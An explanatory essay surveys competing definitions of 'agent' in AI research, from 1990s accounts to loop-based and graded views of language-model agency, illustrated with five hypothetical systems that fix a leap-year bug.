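# What counts as agency in research on tool-using and continually learning language-model agents

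## The basic terms and five example systems

In artificial intelligence, an agent is roughly a system that acts on its surroundings to reach a goal. Some authors count a thermostat as an agent, while others reserve the word for highly independent software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the narrower view, and its glossary defines an AI agent as a system that can plan, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment under little or no human oversight. Researchers now apply the term mostly to systems built around a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. They disagree about whether calling a search engine is enough to make such a system an agent, or whether it must choose its own steps or keep learning after its release.

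*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) illustrates the problem using two papers with "agents" in their titles, both from the 2024 meeting of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

*MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) connects several language models into a pipeline that answers medical questions. A moderator model grades each question as low, moderate or high in complexity, and a recruiter model then assigns doctor roles to other models. A single "primary care" model answers low-complexity questions without further refinement. For moderate ones, a team of specialist models discusses the question in rounds until their opinions match or the rounds run out. High-complexity questions pass through a series of teams that write reports, each building on the last. The models themselves do not change between questions.

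Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, meant something else by the word. Their agent is a program that learns simple video games by trial and error while a person watches and rates it. It contains no language model, and learning is the whole point of it. (Bent files the paper under robotic control, though the tasks are simulated: bowling, a treasure hunt in a maze, hide-and-seek.)

Each team reported gains on its own tests. Kim and colleagues' pipeline came first on seven of ten medical benchmarks, and ten minutes of human feedback raised the success rate of Zhang and colleagues' learner by up to 30% over ordinary training. No single test could sensibly rank the two systems. Bent complains that people who build benchmarks for "agents" write their own unstated assumptions into them, and that the loose usage then spreads to journalism and policy. Even the simplest case is disputed. Bent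 quotes the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who says that prompting a model once clearly doesn't make it an agent. Kim and colleagues handle easy questions in a way that comes very close to this, but they use the term "Agent" in their formula for it, ans = Agent(Q).

### How a language-model system works

A language model is a neural network, made of many simple computing units connected in layers. It takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. Software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the network again, building the answer one fragment at a time. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between units. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting the weights in response to the model's mistakes, first on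 an enormous body of general examples and then on narrower material that fits the model to its intended use. After training, developers normally freeze the weights, so every user runs the same ones and conversations don't change them.

The context, which is the text the model receives on a given run, does vary. It can hold instructions, the conversation so far, documents and the output of other programs, up to a maximum length. A model with frozen weights has no other record of its earlier use, so a past conversation that is missing from the context has no influence on the model's answer.

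A language model produces only text, so it needs other software to do anything else, usually through tool calls. The developer lists programs in the context, with a description of each, and the model can call one by writing a line such as `run_tests(folder="dates")`, which gives the program's name and arguments. Software outside the model recognises the line, runs the program and adds the result to the context, where the model can use it on its next run. A tool, in this sense, is a program outside the model that the model uses by writing such a call, though surveys of the field define the word in several ways.

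The software that recognises the call is part of the harness, which is everything around the model: the standing instructions, the memory, the connections to tools and the code that decides when to run the model again. Many authors prefer "scaffold" or "scaffolding". Bengio and colleagues use the term for the tools and the code that connects them to the model, and they count memory as a tool. They also distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts.

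Reinforcement learning is training by reward. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe it as a cycle of observation, action and reward, and in this branch of the field "agent" is simply the name for the learner. Zhang and colleagues' maze shows the cycle at work. The learner receives an image of the part of the maze it has explored so far, which is the observation. It picks the next place to go, which is the action. The game then returns a reward of −1 for every step taken and +10 for reaching the treasure, so a route of four steps earns 10 − 4 = 6 points and a route of nine steps earns 1. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. What it tries to maximise is usually the expected value of a discounted sum,

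R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Rewards like the treasure are rare, which makes learning slow. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a person rate the learner continuously by moving a mouse, and added the rating to the game's own reward at every step. Meanwhile a second network learned to imitate the person's ratings, so that training could go on after the person had left. Developers of language models use reinforcement learning too, with rewards such as human approval of an answer or a passing test on a piece of code.

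Training a network on a new task can cause catastrophic forgetting, a collapse in its performance on earlier tasks. The same weights serve many skills, so an update that improves the network on the new task can overwrite what an old task depended on. If the new data contain no examples of the old task, nothing in the training procedure prevents this. Continual learning is the attempt to learn from a changing stream of experience while keeping earlier skills.

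### Five systems that fix faults in software

Suppose a software project's function for reading dates crashes on 29 February, and a user has reported the bug. Five systems could try to fix it, all starting from the same language model.

The *one-shot model* answers once. A developer pastes the report and the faulty file into the context, and the model writes a corrected version. The developer then tests it.

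The *fixed workflow* is a program that calls the model at points its developer chose in advance. For every report, it prompts the model to name the file that is probably at fault, loads that file, prompts the model for a correction and runs the project's tests. If the tests pass, it submits the change; if they fail, it forwards the report to a person. The model cannot open a second file, because the program has no step for that. Kim and colleagues' medical pipeline is similar but more elaborate, with the moderator's grade selecting among routes that the researchers laid out.

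In the *tool loop*, the model picks each step. The harness provides tools for searching, reading and editing files and for running tests. The model might reproduce the crash, read the date function, find that the mistake is in another file, edit that file, run the tests, see a new failure and revise the edit. After every call, the harness adds the result to the context and runs the model again, until the model stops calling tools or reaches a step limit. This cycle is called the agent loop. Claude Code, a programming product that Bengio and colleagues list among their examples of AI agents, works this way. The weights are frozen, so only the repaired project remains after the session closes, and the model would start on a similar fault next week with nothing learned from this one.

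The *tool loop with memory* adds a file of notes. Before a session ends, the model can record something useful, for example that the date tests fail unless the computer's clock is set to Greenwich time. The harness puts the file in the context when the next session begins. The model's behaviour may therefore change considerably over many sessions, even though its weights stay the same.

The *weight-updating agent* also runs the loop, but a training procedure keeps changing its weights while it is in use. When the tests pass after a repair, the procedure makes the steps that led there more likely in future. The lesson is stored in the weights, so it needs no notes file and takes up no room in the context. However, this is the only one of the five systems that can suffer catastrophic forgetting while at work. For example, months of repairing date faults might leave it worse at repairing the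 project's web pages. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues described long-term memory and continuous learning from users as an emerging area of development.

For each view of agency in the sections that follow, the test will be which of these five it counts as agents.

### Definitions from the 1990s

Researchers were arguing over the word "agent" long before language models existed. Bent traces its first indexed appearance in AI to a 1973 paper by Carl Hewitt and two co-authors, who described their unit of computation as an "active agent" playing a role from a script. About twenty years later, Hewitt remarked at a workshop that being asked what an agent is embarrasses agent researchers in the same way that being asked what intelligence is embarrasses the rest of AI.

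Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) repeat the remark at the start of their survey, *Intelligent agents*. They thought the lack of a definition need not be a serious problem, since people were building useful things without one, but they feared that "agent" might become a "noise" term, open to misuse and confusing to researchers. So they separated two usages. Under the weak notion, an agent is a computer system with four properties: autonomy (it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state), social ability (it communicates with other agents or people), reactivity (it perceives its environment and responds in good time) and pro-activeness (it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals). The stronger notion, common within AI, adds that designers conceive or build the system in terms usually applied to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention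 and obligation.

One of their examples of the weak notion, the "softbot", resembles a current product. Etzioni and colleagues described it in 1994 as acting by issuing commands to a Unix computer. Some commands change files, and others report what is there. The tool loop repairs software in much the same way, except that a language model chooses the commands.

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of what became the standard AI textbook, use a far less demanding definition. For them, something is an agent if one can see it as taking in its surroundings through sensors and affecting them through effectors. They count a clock as a degenerate agent that perceives nothing, and a calculator's square-root function as an agent whose percepts are keystrokes and whose action is to display a number. They offer the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems" and not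 as a strict way of sorting everything into agents and the rest.

They define "autonomy" demandingly. A system is autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour, which they distinguish in a footnote from merely being out of a human's immediate control. In their judgement, a program that looks up every action in a table prepared beforehand has no autonomy at all, even though it tracks everything it perceives. One could argue that a language model's frozen weights are such a table in compressed form, or that a model which reads a failed test and changes its approach is drawing on experience. The 1995 chapter does not settle which view is right. Later authors, including Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, mostly use "autonomy" in the everyday sense of acting without outside direction.

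Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, argued that Russell and Norvig's definition was too broad, because every program is an agent if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output. They compared ten existing definitions and suspected that each had grown out of the examples its author had in mind. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, and follows its own agenda, with its actions affecting what it senses later. A payroll program does not qualify, because its output does not normally influence its later input and because it runs once and then waits to be called again. A spell checker that runs on request does not qualify for the same reasons, though one that corrects text as the user types might. A thermostat qualifies, which they admitted was strange. The definition does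 not require learning, but agents that learn form a subclass.

These definitions classify the five fault-fixing systems differently. Russell and Norvig's includes all of them, since if a square-root function qualifies, so does a model that reads a report and writes a correction. Franklin and Graesser's excludes the one-shot model, as it does the payroll program. The tool loop qualifies because each edit changes the next test result and the cycle continues until the model ends it. The versions with memory and with changing weights also qualify, but their learning makes no difference to the result. The fixed workflow is harder to classify. It tests its own correction, so its output does affect a later input, but it follows its developer's schedule, which hardly seems to be its "own agenda". However, a thermostat's agenda also comes from its manufacturer. Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion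 gives a firmer reason to exclude the workflow, because it requires initiative and the workflow never takes any.

Three decades later, the loose use of "agent" that they feared is easy to find. Don Schuerman, chief technology officer of the software company Pegasystems, complained in Tech Brew's *What is an AI agent?* that people now apply the word to "anything that's got an LLM [large language model] somewhere inside it". His own company had used it for at least twenty years, usually for autonomous processes running in the background. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven influential definitions, three from the 1990s and four from 2023 and 2024. The newer ones put more emphasis on planning and on tasks that extend over time. Only one of the seven mentions a language model, and none requires an agent to learn.

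## The view that an agent is a model choosing its own steps in a loop

Initiative, or an agenda of one's own, is hard to identify in a program. Engineers who build language-model systems often use a narrower test. They call a system an agent if the model picks a step, receives the result and then picks the next step, and a workflow if the developer fixed the order of the steps in advance.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers published in December 2024, defines workflows as systems in which "LLMs and tools are orchestrated through predefined code paths", and agents as systems in which LLMs "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" and keep control over how they carry out the task. Willison recommended the guide in a blog post of the same title because it states a definition and sticks to it. He complained that most people who use the word "agent" assume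 everyone else shares their meaning.

Much of the appeal of this view is that anyone who can read a system's code can check whether it counts as an agent. They can look for the line that determines which step runs next. In the fixed workflow, that line checks whether the tests passed, while in the tool loop it takes the name of a tool from the model's latest output. This test doesn't depend on whether the model has beliefs or intentions, so people who disagree about machine minds can still classify a system the same way.

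The distinction also affects how developers test systems and which kind they choose. The fixed workflow has two routes, one for passing tests and one for failing tests, and a tester can try both. A tool loop that makes twenty calls with four tools has 4²⁰ possible orders of tools, about 1.1 trillion, even ignoring their arguments. In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 355 papers, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that such systems can take a different path on each run, and that a failure may lie in the model's decisions or in a tool. Anthropic advises developers to use a workflow when they can define the task well and an agent when they cannot predict how many steps it will need. It warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound.

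### One run of the loop

In the example of the date function that crashes on 29 February, the model receives the bug report and first outputs the call `run_tests(folder="dates")`. The harness runs the tests and adds the result to the context. One test fails, on 29 February 2028, because the program gives February only 28 days. The model next calls `read_file("parse.py")`. That file gets the month lengths from another file, so the model calls `read_file("months.py")` and receives a table in which February always has 28 days.

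The model then edits `months.py` to give February 29 days whenever the year is divisible by four, and runs the tests again. The 2028 date now works, but a test that used to pass fails because the function accepts 29 February 1900. That day never existed, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The model corrects its rule and the tests pass. It then writes a short summary with no tool call, so the harness ends the run. The fixed workflow would probably have loaded `parse.py`, failed to fix the fault there and forwarded the report to a person.

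Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, a set of tests in which models must work with badly documented tools, write the cycle in three lines:

s ~ P(s | q, T)

r = e(args)

s′ ~ P(s′ | q, T, c, r)

Here q is the user's request, T is the list of tool descriptions, and s is a text drawn from the model, P. If s contains a tool call c, the tool's program e turns the call's arguments into a result r, and the next text, s′, also depends on c and r. P is the same in the first and third lines, so the model's behaviour changes during the run only because the context grows.

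*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, reduces the cycle to planning, acting, observing and repeating. For the report's purposes, a system without this loop is not an AI agent. The model's freedom within the loop is limited. At each step it usually chooses from a list of tools written by the developer, who can also make the harness pause for a person's approval or stop after a maximum number of steps.

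### How models learned to call tools

Researchers had built such loops before "agent" became the usual word for them. *Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023), a survey of models with added reasoning and tools, describes ReAct, a 2022 method whose prompt included examples of a model alternating between written reasoning and calls to three tools. Two of the tools were for searching Wikipedia and looking things up in it. The third, "finish", returned the answer, so the model ended the run itself by calling it.

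Prompts of this kind usually depended on a person knowing in advance which tool would suit the task. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, wanted the model to learn for itself when a call was worth making. They began with GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion weights, and prompted it with a handful of examples to insert calls into ordinary web text. Their software ran all the calls. It then compared how well the model predicted the next few words of the original text with and without the results, and kept a call only if

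L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ.

L is the loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the words that actually follow. L⁺ is the loss when the model is given both the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of the loss with no call and the loss with a call but no result. The threshold τ is the minimum amount by which a result must reduce the loss. Only the next five text fragments count, with weights that fall from 1/3 to 1/15, so a result has to be useful almost immediately. For a sentence about the length of the Nile, a question-answering tool returned "6,853 km" just before the text gave that figure, and the call scored 2.08. In a sentence about 85 patients (23%), the model used a calculator to divide 85 by 23. The result, 3.70, did not help predict the text, and the call scored −0.02.

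Finally, Schick and colleagues trained GPT-J on the text with the surviving calls left in. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, the trained model scored 40.4%, compared with 7.5% for the original GPT-J and 14.0% for GPT-3, a model about 25 times larger.

Even here, the researchers partly determined when the model used a tool. Normally the model would begin a call only if the token that opens one was the most likely next token. The researchers loosened the rule so that the token only had to be among the ten most likely. On one set of web questions, this raised the share of answers that used a tool from 8.5% to 100%. Under the stricter rule, the model had tended to make calls on questions it would otherwise have answered badly, and the looser rule removed this selectivity.

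Toolformer also had no loop. Schick and colleagues allowed only one call per input so that the model would not keep calling tools without ever answering. The training could not have taught it to chain calls either, because the software had generated each call independently. One test asked about facts that change over time, such as which club Cristiano Ronaldo plays for. The sensible approach was to get the date from the calendar tool and then use it in a question to another tool. The one-call limit made this impossible, and the model used the calendar for only 0.2% of these questions.

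In the leap-year repair, the first call was valuable because of what the model did several calls later. A filter that looks five fragments ahead would miss that value. Reid and colleagues attribute much of current agents' skill to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the outcome, for example by running tests. The reward can then come at the end of a sequence of calls.

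### What counts as a tool

For Mialon and colleagues, a tool is a module outside the model whose output enters the model's context. A rule or a special marker usually triggers the call. *Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (Qin, Hu and colleagues, 2023) starts from human tool use and offers no comparable definition. It describes a system with a controller (usually the model), a set of tools, an environment, a perceiver that handles feedback, and a human. The tools range from robots and sensors to graphical interfaces and program code.

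Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Tools Anyway?*, criticise Qin and colleagues for leaving "tool" undefined and propose a definition somewhat broader than Mialon and colleagues'. Under their Definition 1, a tool is a function that lets a language model use a program outside it, and the model itself must write the call and its arguments. (A program outside the model can still be part of the agent, depending on where one draws the agent's boundary.) The definition is broader in that the output need not return to the context, but narrower in that a call written by other code doesn't count. When the fixed workflow loads the file that the model named, a rule makes the call and the file enters the context, so the loader is a tool for Mialon and colleagues. It probably isn't one for Wang, Cheng and colleagues, because the model supplied only a file name and the developer's program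 wrote the call.

This bears on agency because the later definition has the model make the choice, though it still requires only one. Mialon and colleagues reserve "act" for calling a tool that affects the virtual or physical world and then observing the result, although they sometimes describe every tool call as an action, which they admit is "a slight abuse of term".

### What surveys of language-model agents require

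The surveys of 2023 mostly described agents by their parts. *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) lists four modules. The profile gives the model a role, such as coder or teacher, and sometimes an age and a personality. Memory stores what has happened, planning works out what to do, and action turns decisions into outputs. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides an agent into a brain (mainly the language model), perception and action. It takes its definition from the older literature, in which an agent senses its surroundings, decides and acts. It also treats producing text as an action, so even the one-shot model might count as an agent.

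The profile is probably included because many of the systems under review simulated people, which requires details such as age that a program for repairing date functions doesn't need. In one system that Wang, Ma and colleagues describe, researchers gave GPT-3 the race, age, gender and home state of participants in an American election survey to see whether its answers would match theirs.

Nor do the parts determine who is in charge. Suppose the fixed workflow's developer adds "You are an expert on calendars" to the prompt, stores old reports in a database, and has the model write a plan before each correction. The system now has a profile, memory, planning and action, but it runs in exactly the order its developer laid down. The memory module itself can work by a fixed rule. Wang, Ma and colleagues summarise a common method as choosing the stored item m with the highest value of

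α × recency + β × relevance + γ × importance,

where α, β and γ set the weight of each score. A formula, then, can select the memories that the model sees.

*From Language to Action* (2025) still describes the four modules as a widely adopted design, though it stresses the feedback between them. Definitions from 2026 tend to put the cycle of action and feedback first. Ge and colleagues define an agent as a system that uses a language model as its central decision-maker to choose and carry out actions toward a goal, with the outcomes informing its later decisions. In *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) describe a typical run in which the agent receives a task, thinks, acts, observes and plans again. They regard access to tools as a key difference between agentic systems and language models alone.

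van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook, reduce the construction to "LLM + Harness", where the harness loops through reasoning, acting and observing without a person guiding it. But they also require an agent to adapt its behaviour to feedback, and call learning from experience the most important of its features. Their own list of five agent styles then starts with a single query to a model, with GPT-2 as the example. A query that gets one answer observes no consequences and adapts to nothing, so the list is much looser than the definition. Wang, Ma and colleagues had likewise written in 2023 that agents must learn from their environment. Reid and colleagues require adjustment only within a run, of the kind the model made when its leap-year rule failed.

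### Where Anthropic and LangChain disagree

LangChain sells software for building and monitoring language-model applications. In its June 2024 post *What is an agent?*, Harrison Chase defines an agent as a system that "uses an LLM to decide the control flow of an application". Control flow is the order in which a program carries out its steps, so this looks like a shorter version of Anthropic's definition.

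The two definitions classify routers differently. Suppose a model in a customer-service program labels each message as a refund request or a technical question, and each label starts a fixed procedure. The program is an agent by LangChain's definition because the model decides the control flow. Chase conceded that a simple router of this kind "fits my technical definition, but not the common perception" of an agent. Anthropic uses almost the same example to illustrate routing, which it lists as a workflow rather than an agent. The definitions also differ on Kim and colleagues' medical pipeline, because its moderator model sends each question down one of several prepared routes.

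Anthropic's other examples make its distinction between workflows and agents less clear. In the orchestrator-workers design, a central model divides a task into subtasks that nobody listed in advance and delegates them to other models. The guide recommends this design for coding products that change many files, and classes it as a workflow even though the orchestrator directs much of the process. In the evaluator-optimizer design, one model writes an answer and another criticises it in a loop. When the task is a complex search, the evaluator decides whether more searching is worthwhile. The guide also classes this design as a workflow, even though it runs in a loop and a model can influence when the loop ends.

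Hugging Face's *Workflow vs. Agent* distinguishes workflows from agents by whether a script or a policy (a rule for choosing actions in each situation) directs the run, and explicitly not by whether the program contains a loop. This explains why an evaluator loop with a fixed number of rounds is a workflow, but not how the orchestrator is classified. In these middle cases, one can tell from the code which decisions the model makes, but not how many it must make for the system to count as an agent.

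LangChain's *What is an AI agent?* (Jess Ou, 2026) repeats the company's earlier definition, places the router at the low end of a scale of control, and adds that an agent starts "when the model chooses the next step". A router's model chooses the next step once. A tool loop with two tools and a limit of one call is a router, and raising the limit to twenty would make it what Anthropic calls an agent. LangChain and Anthropic both use "agentic systems" for the whole range, which in Chase (2025), *How to think about agent frameworks*, covers workflows, agents "and everything in between".

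### Three hard cases

*A single tool call.* Wang, Cheng and colleagues apply Russell and Norvig's definition to tools and conclude that a model is an agent only if it has tools for perceiving or changing its environment, so one that uses tools only to compute arguably isn't an agent. By that standard, a model that calls `check_weather()` once qualifies, but one that calls a calculator a thousand times does not. The loop view reverses both results. If a program checks the weather once and finishes its sentence, the model has no next step to choose. A model working through a long calculation chooses each operation based on the last answer, and Anthropic counts any tool result as feedback from the environment.

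The test is best read as requiring that the code allow the model to continue, whether or not it does so in a particular run. It would be odd if the tool loop stopped being an agent whenever a fault was simple enough to repair with one call. This reading keeps the test checkable, but Toolformer would then pass if its limit were raised from one call to twenty, even though its model was never trained on an example of chained calls.

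*A loop without a goal.* A harness could let a model decide every hour which of ten sensors to read, with no instruction about what the readings are for. LangChain's definition includes this system because the model decides the control flow. Ge and colleagues' definition excludes it because it requires actions toward a goal. Anthropic seems to have moved in their direction. Its later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, mentions "persistence toward goal completion" among the strengths of these systems. But a goal is not visible in the code that runs the loop, which is the same whatever the user asks for. The request appears in the context, but its presence doesn't establish that the model is pursuing it. Adding a goal to the definition therefore removes some of its appeal, because the code alone can no longer settle whether a system is an agent.

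Taken literally, LangChain's definition excludes every system without a language model, which makes it hard to defend as a general account of agency. It would exclude Zhang and colleagues' maze learner, which picks a place to go, sees the new view and picks again. Xi and colleagues treat earlier programs for Go and chess as part of the history of agents, and *AI Agents Under Threat* (2024), a survey of security problems, divides AI agents into those based on reinforcement learning and those based on language models. The easiest fix is to read "model" as any component that learned how to choose actions.

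Reid and colleagues go further and say that self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation all have agentic loops. They limit their report to language-model agents only as a matter of scope. But in rule-based automation the developer's rules determine every choice, which is what Anthropic means by a predefined code path. A tool loop has both a loop and a model that controls the next step, so the two are easily mistaken for one criterion. Rule-based automation has only the loop, so proponents of the view must decide which criterion matters more. The view's contrast between agents and workflows depends on the model's control over the next step.

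This view can give strange results. In one of Hallinan and colleagues' tests, a language model plays chess by choosing, at each turn, which of several chess programs will make the move. Under this view, the model directs the game because it selects the steps in the loop, and the programs that pick all the chess moves are its tools.

### Which of the five systems qualify

The one-shot model is not an agent on this view, because the developer decides what to do with its answer. The fixed workflow isn't one either. The model names a file and writes a correction, but the test results determine which branch the program takes, which is a firmer reason for excluding the workflow than Franklin and Graesser's definition could supply. If the model first sorted reports into faults and requests for new features, and the program handled each kind differently, LangChain would call the system an agent,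 but Anthropic would still call it a workflow.

The tool loop qualifies as an agent under both definitions and is the standard case. The tool loop with memory and the weight-updating agent also qualify because they run the loop, and they would qualify without the notes file or the weight updates. A version of the one-shot model that learned from every correction would not qualify, however much it improved, because it would still give only one answer at a time.

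## The view that agency comes in degrees

Under the loop view, raising a limit from one tool call to twenty can turn a router into an agent. Many authors no longer look for such a line and instead ask how agent-like a system is. Ng argues for this approach in *Welcoming Diverse Approaches Keeps Machine Learning Strong*, a letter for his education company, DeepLearning.AI. He sees a "gray zone" between prompting a model once and running a program that plans, uses tools and works through many steps. He prefers the adjective "agentic" because it lets people discuss systems in that zone without first deciding which are true agents.

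Ng's main concern is the health of the field. Machine learning researchers accepted even linear regression, which Legendre and Gauss used in the early 1800s. But about twenty years ago, some statistics departments dismissed machine learning as "not really statistics", and it grew mostly in computer science. This history supports a generous definition better than a graded one, because researchers count linear regression as machine learning without measuring how far it qualifies.

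Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) treat agency as a matter of degree in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper, because they see no clear line between agents and models like GPT-4 and expect progress along several dimensions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel worry about regulation. They argue that if the same standards apply to very different agents, weak ones will face needless barriers and strong ones will escape proper oversight.

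### Six scales side by side

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) tie increasing agency to four characteristics: underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to do so. Directness of impact is the degree to which it affects the world without a person in between. Goal-directedness means that the system acts as if built for a particular measurable objective.

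Shavit and colleagues judge a system's agency by how adaptably it can achieve complex goals in complex environments with little supervision, and they treat each part of that description as a separate dimension. Bent reports that Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), merged the earlier dimensions into three categories and also considered the user interface and the system's design. In the working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton represent each agent as a point in a space with many dimensions, starting with seven.

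| Scale | Dimensions | Learning or adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues (2023) | Underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness, long-term planning | No |
| Shavit and colleagues (2023) | Goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability, independent execution | Adaptability to unexpected circumstances |
| Kapoor and colleagues (2024), as Bent describes them | Environmental complexity, user interface, system design | Not as a category of its own |
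| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | No |
| Bent (2025) | Environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and adaptation, autonomy | Yes |
| Chai and Railton (2025, updated 2026) | Representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, autonomy | Yes |

The entries in the last column don't all mean the same thing. A system could score highly on Shavit and colleagues' adaptability if it handles a surprise well, even if it forgets the surprise the next day. Chai and Railton also require the system to notice when an outcome differs from what it expected and to revise its expectations. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also lists adaptation among its characteristics of increasingly agentic systems. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*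 (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach, treating "preference rigidity" as a dimension of agency alongside independent operation and goal persistence.

Even authors who include learning in their accounts of agency can disagree about what counts as learning. Chai and Railton describe a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room by wandering around it. Bent also discusses a vacuum cleaner that stores maps, but she treats this as temporal coherence, the ability to keep track of things over time, and says that the machine cannot improve with experience. The same disagreement could arise over a language model's notes file.

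Kasirzadeh and Gabriel built their scale from the seven definitions they compared. None of these requires learning, so it is unsurprising that the scale omits it. However, they acknowledge that generality isn't explicit in every definition, and they included it because researchers have long been interested in it. That reason could also apply to learning.

### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish six levels of autonomy, based on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars. An A.0 system can do only what its principal, usually a person, tells it to do. An A.1 system automates a single task. An A.2 system automates several, but the principal must be ready to take control at any time. An A.3 system does most tasks alone and relies on the principal for critical decisions. An A.4 system can do everything alone in certain circumstances, and the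 principal oversees it in all others. An A.5 system needs no oversight at all. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider this level undesirable unless the system's capabilities are limited and well aligned and its effects are contained.

Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and change it. A system's score depends on how much it can change the environment and how much that environment matters to people. A simulated environment, such as a game, has fixed boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the system affects the world only through people who interpret its output and act on it. In a physical environment, the system acts directly on objects, and some effects may be irreversible.

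| Environment | Observation only | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Constrained effects are typically local and temporary, intermediate ones are substantial and lasting, and comprehensive impact approaches full control of the environment. The matrix follows a simple rule. Give the three kinds of impact the values 1, 2 and 3, and the three environments the values 0, 1 and 2. Outside the observation-only column, every entry is then

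efficacy = impact + environment.

In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scoring, moving to a more consequential environment counts as much as gaining more control within an environment. They present the scores as heuristics and say that the weights may need adjusting.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest measuring impact by empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. In a fully predictable world, an agent that can bring about n distinguishable outcomes has an empowerment of log₂ n bits. Four moves give 2 bits if each leads to a different view, and 0 bits if they all lead to the same one. They use a version that runs from 0 to 1, with the boundaries between constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact at 0.33 and 0.67. This would help with the columns of the matrix, but it wouldn't distinguish influence over a game from influence over a power station.

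On the scale for goal complexity, a GC.0 system has no goal. A GC.1 system pursues a single goal fairly directly, and a GC.2 system needs a more complex sequence of actions to reach its goal. A GC.3 system breaks a goal into subgoals, and a GC.4 system must balance and order many of them. A GC.5 system can also generate its own goals without limit. On the scale for generality, a G.1 system handles one task, such as a single game, a G.2 system handles a family of related tasks, and a G.3 system handles tasks in several domains. A G.5 system handles every human cognitive task.

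Together, the four scores make up what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call an agentic profile. They drew up four examples:

| Dimension | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

AlphaGo chooses its Go moves without supervision, though people start and end the games. ChatGPT-3.5 can influence the world only through its readers. Claude 3.5 can carry out long sequences of actions and operate other software. Waymo's driverless car can only drive, but it does so in real traffic while balancing safety, speed and comfort.

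Some of these scores are debatable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo E.1 because it cannot change the rules and affects only the outcome of games. But they also credit it with complete mastery of its simulated environment, which sounds like comprehensive impact and would score E.3. They rate its goal complexity below ChatGPT-3.5's, although they compare a complex goal to a maze with many steps and many choices at each one, and a game of Go can run to more than two hundred moves with hundreds of options at many of them. Higher levels go to systems that can split a goal into subgoals. ChatGPT-3.5 receives GC.3 on that basis, even though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say it lacks the reasoning needed to split up sufficiently complex requests.

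### How one new tool changes the score

Suppose the date function that crashes on 29 February belongs to a program that schedules the heating in office buildings, and the tool loop is assigned to fix it. The loop works on a copy of the project, and a developer reviews each correction and decides whether to install it. The loop affects the buildings only through the developer, so the environment is mediated. Its impact is constrained because it can change only a few files. The matrix entry is E.2.

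The developer then adds a tool, `release(version)`, that installs the corrected program in the buildings. The boilers now respond to the model's edits with nobody in between, which makes the environment physical. If the program runs in one small office, the impact may still be constrained, and the score rises to E.3. If it runs in hundreds of buildings and the changes last, the impact is intermediate and the score is E.4, the same as Waymo's. The model's weights are identical throughout, and removing the tool would return the score to E.2.

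The new tool also raises the loop's autonomy, so adding one line to the list of tools has changed two of the four scores. Before, the developer made the critical decision about whether to install a correction, which suggests A.3. With the tool, the loop can do the whole job alone in ordinary circumstances, which is closer to A.4.

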